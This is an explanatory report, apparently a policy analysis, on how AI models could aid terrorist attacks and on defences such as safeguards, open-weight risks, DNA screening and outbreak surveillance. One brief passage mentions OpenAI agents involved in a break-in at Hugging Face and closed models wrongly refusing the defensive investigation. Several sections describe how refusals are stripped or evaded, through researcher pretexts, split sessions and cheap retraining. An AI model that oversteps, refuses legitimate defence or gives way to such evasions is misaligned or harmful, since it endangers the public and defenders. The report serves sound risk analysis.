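The Islamic State's history supports both sides. Broekaert and Clarke describe how its vehicle bombs became more lethal through years of trial and error, then declined in quality during the battle of Mosul in 2017 as its skilled engineers died. This fits the view that hands-on experience matters more than instructions. Yet the group also turned commercial drones into weapons without state help.

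The group's official guidance on AI has so far been amateurish. In June 2025 a magazine published by its Afghan branch declared that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, but soon withdrew the claim. The magazine's suggestions for using chatbots included finding ideas for a modest-fashion business. But Broekaert and Clarke warn that supporters usually try new technology before the organisation endorses it, so the magazine may lag behind what members are doing.

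CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A model can explain things faster and adapt its advice to the user, so inexperienced attackers may become modestly more competent. But many attacks fail because people panic, make careless mistakes or cannot organise the practical side, and advice from a chatbot only partly solves these problems. The lone-attacker cases fit this forecast fairly well.

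Even a modest improvement in common kinds of attack could lead to many deaths. Breaking Defense argues that AI companies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction and neglect guns and bombs, with which terrorists already kill thousands of people every year. It compares the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, which killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris the same year, which killed 130. It attributes such differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve. But the Paris attacks also involved more attackers, whom a chatbot cannot supply. Several coordinated teams carried them out, compared with a married couple in San Bernardino.

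Breaking Defense is probably right that an AI-assisted attack is more likely to involve a bomb than a virus. A bombing could also be catastrophic. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, more than three times the threshold in California's statute. But the statute would not cover a similar bombing by someone who had a chatbot's advice, because it applies to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not with ordinary explosives.

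### What ordinary attacks reveal about extreme ones

A long record of shootings and bombings is good evidence about the next typical attack but poor evidence about a rare attack thousands of times worse, which could be a serious possibility and still be missing from the record. Capable chatbots have been public for about four years. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe were 5% a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 81%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 99.6%. The absence of a catastrophe so far therefore does little to distinguish between these two estimates, although one is 50 times the other. It does count against much higher estimates, since at 50% a year the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be only about 6%.

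The people behind an extreme attack may also differ from those behind ordinary ones. Most terrorist groups want political change and depend on supporters they would not want to infect. CSIS therefore sees more danger from cults and from individuals who want mass death or the collapse of society. Aum Shinrikyo fit this description, and the Palm Springs bomber, who opposed human reproduction, seems to have come close. The caution of political groups is weak evidence of how such people would behave.

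This reply explains how CSIS can expect gradual change and still think that a small chance of catastrophe justifies sustained vigilance. It does not show that an extreme attack is likely. The people with the most destructive aims are few, and apart from Aum they have rarely had money, laboratories or trained colleagues. Broekaert and Clarke take a similar position to CSIS, concluding that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likely ones only moderately more severe.

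### What developers can and cannot see

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* called Anthropic's report clear evidence that some actors will try to misuse AI. The article notes that the report does not address claims that an AI-driven catastrophe is close. The missile case is good evidence of attempted misuse, but the biological cases are weaker evidence because the purpose of the research is unknown and it may not have been attempted misuse.

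The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds it encouraging that Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case. But a company can only report the misuse it has noticed, so its published cases will consist of successes. The disruption also did not always last. The operator of the online platform behind the chikungunya case was using Claude again within days of the ban.

As with the hacking cases, Anthropic picked the most notable examples, so readers cannot tell from its report how common such misuse is or whether it is increasing. Because the company withheld the names of the scientists and institutions, outsiders cannot easily check its account of the biological cases. The company has reasons to look vigilant but not dangerous, so it is hard to say whether its choices might overstate or understate the misuse.

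A warning sign is also only useful if someone acts on it. Broekaert and Clarke write that before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI failed to act appropriately on chats by the attacker that had raised an alert.

A developer may miss misuse even on its own hosted models. The Yemeni group split its work so that no single session revealed its full aim, and some users in the chikungunya case reached Claude through services that keep no record of conversations. The same platform came to send other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic could not track those requests. Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic says it does, but each one sees only part of the evidence at first.

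Developers cannot see what people do with open-weight models on private computers. The researcher who wrote the software for attacking air defences was running one this way alongside Claude. A user on an Islamic State chat server recommended local models because no company could pass the questions on to the police. Broekaert and Clarke therefore think few AI-assisted plots are known because outsiders can see so little. They may be right, but the missing evidence is equally consistent with there being few plots.

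## Can safeguards hold when a model can be downloaded or comes from abroad?

A developer that hosts its own model has several chances to stop an attacker and can correct its mistakes afterwards. If it publishes the weights, it gives up most of those chances. A foreign developer may never have tried to stop attackers, and a threatened country's government may be unable to make it try.

### Layers of protection on a hosted model

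Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, describes the full set of protections in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The developer first removes hazardous research from the training data, so that the model learns less of it. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. In the best current methods, automated systems look for weaknesses and the developer trains the model to resist them, which usually takes more than a million hours of chip time. Filters and account monitoring then catch some of what the model fails to refuse, and the company can restrict anyone who keeps asking about biological hazards.

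The layers work better together than separately. Suppose a model answers 5% of disguised requests and the filters miss 5% of those answers. One attempt in 400 then gets through. Someone who could make 1,000 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the company closed the account after ten attempts, the chance would be about 2.5%. Attackers can open new accounts, so the protection also depends on how hard that is. The example is optimistic in assuming that the two layers fail independently, because wording that misleads the model may also mislead a filter built from a similar model.

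Casper points out that a model able to help with legitimate virology can probably help with dangerous virology too, so a developer that blocks everything risky also turns away vaccine researchers. Vetted access is meant to solve this by giving sensitive help only to people whose identity and work the developer has checked. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test based on the same idea. It includes requests that models should refuse for the public but answer for verified researchers, and 144 harmless prompts that they should always answer. Across 52 models from ten developers, behaviour on the hazardous requests varied by more than 90 percentage points.

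Such a wide range means a safeguard's strength depends heavily on who built it. Casper considers the full set of layers quite strong and says no known attack defeats it, though he does not call it perfect. Ordinary products can be much weaker. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that four leading hosted chatbots had at first refused its undercover investigators but later given them viable plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. Developers aim their strictest filters at biological and chemical weapons, so the result is weaker evidence about safeguards against those weapons.

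### Capability levels and voluntary promises

Developers decide how much protection a model needs partly by testing what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. One of them, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter filters and better security for its weights as a precaution, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

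Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of these types, and CB-2 if it could help more capable attackers make novel ones with the potential for much greater damage. The company's doubts about Mythos 5 in June 2026 concerned CB-2.

OpenAI also has two levels, which it applies separately to biology, hacking and other dangers. "High" means a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" means it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking.

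Setting levels in advance makes it harder for a company to justify dropping precautions just before a profitable launch. But where no law requires the levels, they are voluntary, and companies write, apply and revise them themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

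This makes some sense, since a pause by one company achieves little if attackers can use another company's model. It also means the most careful developers may lower their standards because of the least careful one. An open-weight release abroad could therefore weaken the safeguards on unrelated hosted models.

### What remains after a download

Publishing the weights affects each layer differently:

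| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous material out of the training data | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | Still helps, unless the user supplies what is missing |
| Trained refusals | Block many harmful requests | Work until someone removes them |
| Filters | Check requests and answers | Run only if the user wants them to |
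| Account monitoring | Can reveal repeated attempts | No company sees the requests |
| Vetted access | Keeps sensitive help for approved users | Everyone has the same access |
| Repairs after release | Reach every user at once | Old copies stay as they were |

In a 2026 study, Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, and her colleagues tested several open-weight models. They found the models' abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models, and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. Guerra concludes that many capable actors could obtain a highly capable model that doesn't refuse requests. Casper estimates that such modifications cost hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most.

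Many biology tests have become too easy to distinguish between models, so the finding about comparable abilities needs some caution. Guerra also calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway. The study is good evidence that the safeguards on these models do not hold, but it does not measure how much more likely an attack has become.

Many people do not need to remove the safeguards themselves, because others upload copies with the safeguards already removed. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face. By October 2026 he put the number at 15,000. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories, or download pages, that advertised models as having no safeguards. The counts probably differ because the searches differed, and several repositories may hold versions of the same model. Still, Casper's figures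 suggest that the supply roughly doubled in a year.

Keeping hazardous knowledge out of training, the first row of the table, is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, because nobody can retrieve what a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data. The resulting models resisted hostile retraining far better than models with safeguards added later. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, so the method would hinder a novice more than an expert with the right papers. It is also likely to work less well for hacking, which uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

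Casper estimated that careful selection of training data makes a model about ten times as resistant, but said current techniques still fail fairly soon. Guerra thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever build safeguards that nobody can remove. Developers have also begun to offer separate filters for open-weight models. The French company Mistral released a small one called Shieldstral, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A hospital could use it to keep its own chatbot from giving dangerous answers, but an attacker would leave it off.

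A developer can at least test before release how its model could be misused, but few seem to. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

### A terrorism test for 134 models

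ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested how readily 134 models agree to help a terrorist, sending each more than 200 requests in three rounds. In one round the researchers openly declared a terrorist aim, and in another they claimed to be safety researchers. 81 models failed and only two passed completely.

A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The score measures how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more serious subjects. A model that gave such an answer to only 1% of mass-casualty requests would have an 87% chance of failing if it faced 200 of them. So the failure of three in five models does not mean that those models usually help terrorists.

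Models were almost nine times as likely to answer when the user claimed to be a researcher, though even then they answered in only 16.9% of attempts. This is a good argument for vetted access, in which the company checks such claims. CBS News reports that open-weight and closed models scored similarly, while ENTER.CO reports that large companies' closed models did better on average. Both could be true if the difference was small.

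Every model that had been stripped of its safeguards failed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta introduced in 2024, scored 97 in its original form and about 3 once stripped. In 2024, stripped versions of new models took more than 24 days on average to appear online. They now take less than three, so a high score on release day is a poor guide to how the versions available by the end of that week would score.

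The test measures whether a model provides what someone asks for. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that it does not measure whether a person could act on the answer. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on an earlier pilot, says that the benchmark compares models' "operational uplift", but a test without human participants cannot measure uplift. The article argues more convincingly that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat. A small model from 2024 may answer every request and still give poor advice. Even the frontier models in Active Site's laboratory trial, with their usual filters off, often misled the novices.

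Tech Against Terrorism found evidence of only one case of extremists using a model stripped of its refusals. A neo-Nazi had used the model to build an extremist chatbot and charged people for access. The organisation wants public websites to ban stripped models and developers to make refusals harder to remove, but it does not want to end open-weight releases.

Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that some of these recommendations are incompatible with open research. He also argues that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful, because refusals can block useful work. That is true, but a website could require users to identify themselves before downloading the most capable models without refusals. This would at least deter casual users.

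### How much time a restriction buys

If a company withholds a dangerous ability from the public, attackers can wait until an open-weight model offers it. Casper says open-weight models stay fairly reliably about six months behind closed ones. AISI found a lag of four to five months on its narrower cyber tasks and a longer one on its simulated networks. Restricting the best hosted models might therefore delay widespread access by roughly half a year, and perhaps longer for complicated attacks.

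When models improve quickly, a six-month lag is a large gap in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can complete tasks about 40% as long as the best model can. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. Casper said in October 2026 that an open-weight system with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might arrive around Christmas. Haigh's forecast that open-weight models will match the Astra models on Zero Energy during 2027 implies a similar delay.

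The delay could also be much shorter. If a second company hosts an equally capable model with weak safeguards, restricting the first company's model adds almost no delay. The lag is also an average over many skills, so an open-weight model could catch up in virology sooner than in programming, or the reverse. Nobody has measured the lag in how much models help people in a wet lab, which would be more relevant to biological weapons than any written test.

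Hardware is a further obstacle for some attackers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each took only half a byte, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary laptop has. A lone individual would probably have to rent computers or use a company that runs the model for customers. Either option would again involve a business that might notice something wrong and that a regulator might reach. Criminal groups and states can buy their own machines, and smaller models already run on laptops. Tech Against Terrorism ran a stripped version of a new Alibaba model on a laptop, and it answered requests about a biological toxin and explosives.

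### Foreign developers, stolen weights and copying

Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. Within a day of its release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot says the model still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, and doing well at programming does not prove that a model could help with a catastrophic attack.

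Safeguards on these models are consistently weak, according to CNAS (2026), which draws on five US government reports on Chinese models, all by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. American regulators have little leverage over a foreign company such as Moonshot, which lets anyone download its models' weights for free.

Beijing has power over Moonshot, but so far it has mostly encouraged openness. President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech the day after Kimi K3's release. The Wire China argues that limits may now be necessary. China has its own reasons to impose them. A chemical or biological attack could happen there too, and The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out that Chinese companies are the leading distributors of models that permanently escape the government's internet censorship, which is the most sophisticated in the world.

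Foreign developers can also benefit from models whose weights are private, for example through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but it lacks the original's filters and account monitoring, and its developer can publish the weights. Companies that host models can look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, though legitimate business customers also send very large numbers of requests.

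Distillation could partly explain why the lag is so short. If so, keeping a powerful model from the general public would have a second benefit, because rivals could not train their own models on its outputs. It is uncertain how much this would lengthen the lag, since those rivals also make real advances of their own.

Theft would be worse than distillation because there would be no lag. The most plausible thief is a state's intelligence service. It might keep the weights secret for its own use, in which case terrorists would gain nothing, or it might pass them to a group it sponsors. Better security at the developer can make theft harder. An export ban alone does little, because spies would take the weights without seeking a licence.

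The United States has tried using export controls on hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The order worked quickly against a company that obeys American law, but it had no effect on Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 about five weeks later.

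Before a model's weights are published, a government can restrict their transfer, access to a hosted version of the model, and the sale of the advanced chips that developers use for training. Once the weights are published, a licence requirement cannot bring them back. Khawam argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing power is a plausible chokepoint for very large models, because few people own enough of it to run them, but a poor one for models that can run on a laptop.

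CNAS wants the United States to go further and act directly to weaken China's AI developers. If that slowed them down, Chinese models would fall further behind American ones, and each restriction on an American model would work for longer before a comparable Chinese model appeared. But models already online would remain available, and developers in other countries could publish new ones. The policy might also make the Chinese government less willing to agree to limits, and it is the government best placed to enforce them on Chinese companies.

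### The Belfer Center's predictions

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper published with several colleagues in October 2026, examines how these weaknesses could lead to a disaster. The co-authors include Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members. A pre-mortem imagines that something has gone wrong and looks for the likely causes. The paper covers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, describes two hypothetical scenarios, and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

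Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the first major event to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the dangers that companies and government institutes concentrate on. He also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because well-protected hosted models are difficult to misuse consistently, while the alternatives are easy to obtain and only months behind.

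An attack through a hosted model with a full set of strong safeguards would count against the second expectation. But this would be a fair test only if someone defined "poorly safeguarded" before the attack. Otherwise people could call any model poorly safeguarded once an attacker had misused it, and no attack could count against the expectation. One way to avoid this would be to use a score published before the attack, such as the model's result on SecureBio's test.

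The first expectation seems less certain, because a bombing could also be catastrophic and the known cases mostly involve explosives. Casper cites the November 2025 bombing in Delhi as a sign of some capability in chemistry because the plotters reportedly consulted models about making substances such as ricin, a poison, but the attack itself used explosives. If the first major AI-assisted attack were also a bombing, it would either refute the prediction or fall outside its scope, depending on how one reads the paper's focus on cyber, biological and chemical terrorism.

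Casper is less precise about timing. He thinks a major attack will happen eventually, and that recent trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. If 2027 passes without a major attack, his near-term warning will look less plausible, but no number of years without one could disprove his long-term claim. That claim relies on his view that any harmful ability AI can have will eventually spread widely, but spread alone would not be enough to cause an attack.

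Investigators might also misjudge which model an attacker used. A hosted model leaves records with its provider, but a downloaded one may leave traces only on a computer the attacker can destroy. Investigators could therefore undercount attacks that used open-weight models, which would make the second expectation look less accurate than it was.

### The case for open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. In their letter, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some signatories have a commercial interest in open-weight models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. Anthropic, which did not sign,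 makes its money from hosted models.

The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the letter's argument. When the company investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, advanced closed models refused to help because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. Arranging vetted access beforehand could have solved the problem, but few organisations know in advance that they will need it. The case shows that strict safeguards can block defenders when they urgently need help, but it does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

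Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing models with dangerous abilities, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a criminal group can. Both may be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face had specialists who could put a new model to work within days and most hospitals have no such staff.

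Open weights also allow outsiders to check developers' claims. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same version of a model and look for hidden flaws without needing the company's permission. Much of the work on safeguards depends on this access, including the studies by RAND and by O'Brien and colleagues. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that startups, educators and governments get tools they would otherwise lack. Because anyone can offer a published model as a service, open weights also put pressure on the largest companies' prices.

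Another argument for open weights is that they limit the power of AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open-weight AI as the only kind a user can truly own, whereas a company provides a hosted model on its own terms. If AI becomes essential to work and public life, a few companies could gain great influence over everyone else. The June export order showed the risk of relying on hosted models, because customers who depended on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 lost access over a dispute they had no part in, while anyone running a downloaded model could carry on.

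None of these benefits requires publishing every model immediately. A developer could host a new model first, see how people use it, and publish the weights only after testing what a modified version could do. Transformer favours clear thresholds for open release, partly because a single major misuse could turn the public against all open models. But developers who ignore the thresholds would gain users from those who respect them.

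Supporters of openness also argue that only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, should count against its release. OpenAI made a version of this argument in August 2025, when it published its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology and hacking. The retrained model performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the High level for biology. In biology, the retrained model was at most slightly better than open-weight models already available.

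This was a sensible way to judge gpt-oss, because it tested the model as an attacker might use it and compared it with what attackers already had. The result is less certain for later years, because people can combine a published model with better software and training methods that came out after the developer tested it.

The argument from marginal risk is also weak for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level, because attackers had nothing like it before. A country that bans its own developers from publishing such models therefore gains most if no foreign developer has published an equivalent. Once a foreign developer has published one, attackers can download it, but the ban still deprives the country's researchers and companies of the benefits of openness.

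## What protects people from attackers whom AI rules do not reach?

Someone who has downloaded a capable model still has to get materials, act before anyone notices, and hurt people who may have masks, vaccines or backups. Governments and companies can make each of these steps harder without knowing which model the attacker used. Many of these defences existed before chatbots and also work against natural epidemics or ordinary crime.

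In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of this kind, meant to prevent a pandemic-scale biological attack. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the strategy contains nine measures. RAND describes four layers of defence: managing access to information, keeping attackers away from materials, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly while tracing who was responsible. Steph Guerra, the lead author, says safeguards on models might stop a lone attacker but will not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state programme. She told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

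### Access to information

Safeguards on models are part of this layer, but most fail once the weights are public. RAND also wants to protect biological data and specialised software. Besides chatbots, biologists use models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked, Hindustan Times reports. Such models can be fairly small, so limits on computing power hardly affect them, but they need good data.

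Drug companies already keep much of their data private. Guerra worries more about what universities and research institutes publish, and proposes tiered access, in which only verified scientists could use the data most open to misuse. Human genome data is a precedent, since researchers already work with managed access to it for privacy and security reasons.

Access tiers can protect new data much better than old data, because people keep copies of whatever is already online. The tiers could also slow medicine if the people who grant access are too cautious. The filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions until an update in August 2026 cut these false alarms by about 85%.

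### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA sequences from companies or make them on their own machines. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic code would need such DNA, which a chatbot cannot supply. In Active Site's trial, the organisers supplied the volunteers' materials.

To screen an order, the company first checks that the buyer is who they claim to be, belongs to a genuine institution and has a plausible use for the order. It then uses software to compare the ordered sequence with DNA from dangerous organisms and genes for toxins. Harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with dangerous relatives, so a match alone proves little. An expert at the company examines the match and asks the customer what the DNA is for. If the answer is unconvincing, the company can refuse the order and alert the authorities. Investigators can also trace an order after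 an attack if the company keeps records.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling on the United States to legally require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and keep records. The letter describes screening as "one of the best understood and least disruptive biosecurity measures available". The signatories have an interest in this requirement, because it would fall on DNA companies rather than their own. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that some in the DNA industry also support legal requirements. A company that screens has reason to want its competitors to bear the same cost.

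U.S. rules on DNA screening are still incomplete. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a new federal policy covers federally funded science and leaves the rest to Congress. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Congress had not passed a universal requirement by the autumn.

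The UK government has issued guidance on screening, but companies may ignore it. Its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, says ministers aim to decide within a year whether to put the guidance into law. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but such a proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

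Voluntary screening stops a smaller share of attackers than the share of sales it covers. If companies with 90% of sales screened their orders, a determined buyer would look for a seller among the rest. Buyers could also look in countries that don't require screening. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen to sell in the United States. That would give companies with American customers a strong reason to comply, but not those that sell only at home.

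Screening software also has limits. In 2025 a Microsoft team showed that AI-designed proteins could evade some of it, then helped fix the weakness (The Washington Times, 2025). CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers such design well beyond today's most advanced AI. Examining the digital records of a design before anyone makes the DNA could supplement the software, and *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes this among its priorities.

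A larger gap is that many attacks need no synthetic DNA. Screening would not have stopped Aum's sarin attacks, the Rajneeshees' salmonella poisonings or the anthrax letters of 2001. The British government is separately reviewing how easily people can obtain plants from which they could extract lethal toxins. Screening is therefore most useful against someone trying to build a dangerous virus that they cannot get any other way. That group is narrow, but it includes some of the attackers who could do the most harm.

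### Detecting an outbreak early

An attacker can release a pathogen without anyone noticing. Tokyo police learned of Aum's anthrax release two years after it happened, and a contagious agent would have spread widely by then. If the number of cases doubled every three days, an outbreak found ten days sooner would be about a tenth of the size.

Britain is building two kinds of surveillance that could help. The first monitors sewage for infections across whole neighbourhoods, including among people who never see a doctor. The UK Health Security Agency has set up a system covering 31 sites and tested for 12 priority pathogens. Tests for particular pathogens are cheap and sensitive, but they cannot detect any others.

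The other method, metagenomics, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so doctors do not have to guess what to look for. Eighteen National Health Service sites are setting it up for patients with severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. In a national pilot last winter, the method detected microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples.

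These results are encouraging for the care of individual patients, but they are weaker evidence of how soon the system would recognise an attack. The samples came from people who were already ill, many of whom presumably had ordinary infections. An expert would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence was dangerous. A commentary in War on the Rocks claims that adversaries can already design agents to evade surveillance built for natural diseases. That seems to overstate what attackers can do now, but the possibility is a good reason to favour methods that do not rely on a list.

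### Vaccines, protective equipment and deterrence

Once doctors have found a new pathogen, vaccine developers need time. The British government supports the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of a new threat. If 100 people were infected at the start and cases doubled every week, there would still be about two million cases after 100 days. If masks, isolation and better ventilation lengthened the doubling time to two weeks, there would be about 14,000.

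One use of protective equipment is therefore to reduce infections until a vaccine is ready. It also works against a pathogen that nobody has identified, whereas stockpiled drugs may not. Britain is replenishing its stocks and arranging contracts for more. It also has a new Moderna centre in Oxfordshire, which can develop and make mRNA vaccines. Researchers can adapt these to a new pathogen fairly quickly because they mainly need to change the vaccine's genetic instructions, but they must still show that the new version is safe and effective.

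RAND treats this preparation as a form of deterrence. An attacker who expects a small outbreak, a quick vaccine and an arrest has less to gain from attacking. The Belfer Center makes a similar case for what it calls "deterrence by resilience" in an August 2026 report.

Whether this would work depends on the attacker. A state may give up a weapon that no longer offers a military advantage, but Aum kept trying after repeated failures. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concludes that deterrence has to fit particular actors and types of attack, and that societies will have to accept some biological insecurity.

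Tracing an attack is also difficult. The scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish the source of the 2001 anthrax letters. Britain and four other European countries concluded from biological samples that Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a rare toxin, but he died in a Russian prison, so there were few other suspects. A release in a crowded airport would leave many more suspects. British laboratories have run a first exercise in detecting genetic engineering from computer data, and plan to have an initial forensic service in 2027.

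Preparedness helps a country even if it deters nobody, because fewer people fall ill when attacks happen. It also helps if no attack comes. For example, officials used Britain's new Biothreats Radar, which combines outbreak information from across government, during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026.

### Giving defenders the model first

The nearest equivalent to a vaccine in computing is a software patch, and early access to a model gives defenders time to write one. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The UK's AI Security Institute got early access for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

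Early access is useful only if the people who have it can tell others what to fix. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that in October 2026 organisations around the world rushed to repair two critical flaws that AI had helped find in widely used technology. Researchers had also warned of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The British government was among those that took some websites offline as a precaution. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says there had been no reports of successful attacks at that point.

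Early access should work roughly like this, with defenders making the repair before attackers arrive. But this case was favourable because a government can switch off a website for a day, which a hospital cannot do with the system that tracks its patients' medicines.

Britain is spending £130 million on doing this more systematically. A new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre will receive £70 million to use AI to search for flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The other £60 million is for a "National Cyber Shield", in which AI agents will help defend against attacks. Neither will help much unless the owners of vulnerable systems have staff who can install the repairs. Offline backups and practised recovery plans also work when the attacker has found a flaw that nobody else knows about or has stolen a password.

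### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in the same package and describes it as the world's first organisation dedicated to AI biosecurity. Its first tasks are to detect emerging biological threats earlier and speed up development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Neither task requires control over the attacker's model.

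The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, access to its models and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its biological AI models. A further £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures brings the government's wider biosecurity initiative to £165 million.

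Up to two thirds of the lab's headline £300 million is therefore not cash. Credits are useful for analysing genetic data or choosing vaccine candidates, but they cannot pay for a clinical trial or a nurse to take samples. The lab will also rely on companies whose products may add to the risk it studies. This reliance matters less than it would if the lab were a regulator, because a separate body, the AI Security Institute, tests the companies' models. The lab has not yet published results, so it is too early to say whether frontier models will speed up the slow parts of biodefence.

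### The adaptation buffer

All these defences take time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should use the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to everyone else. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer.

Her argument starts from two opposing trends. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. A government can track the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous computing centres. But to stop anyone from getting AI with a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the necessary equipment gets cheaper.

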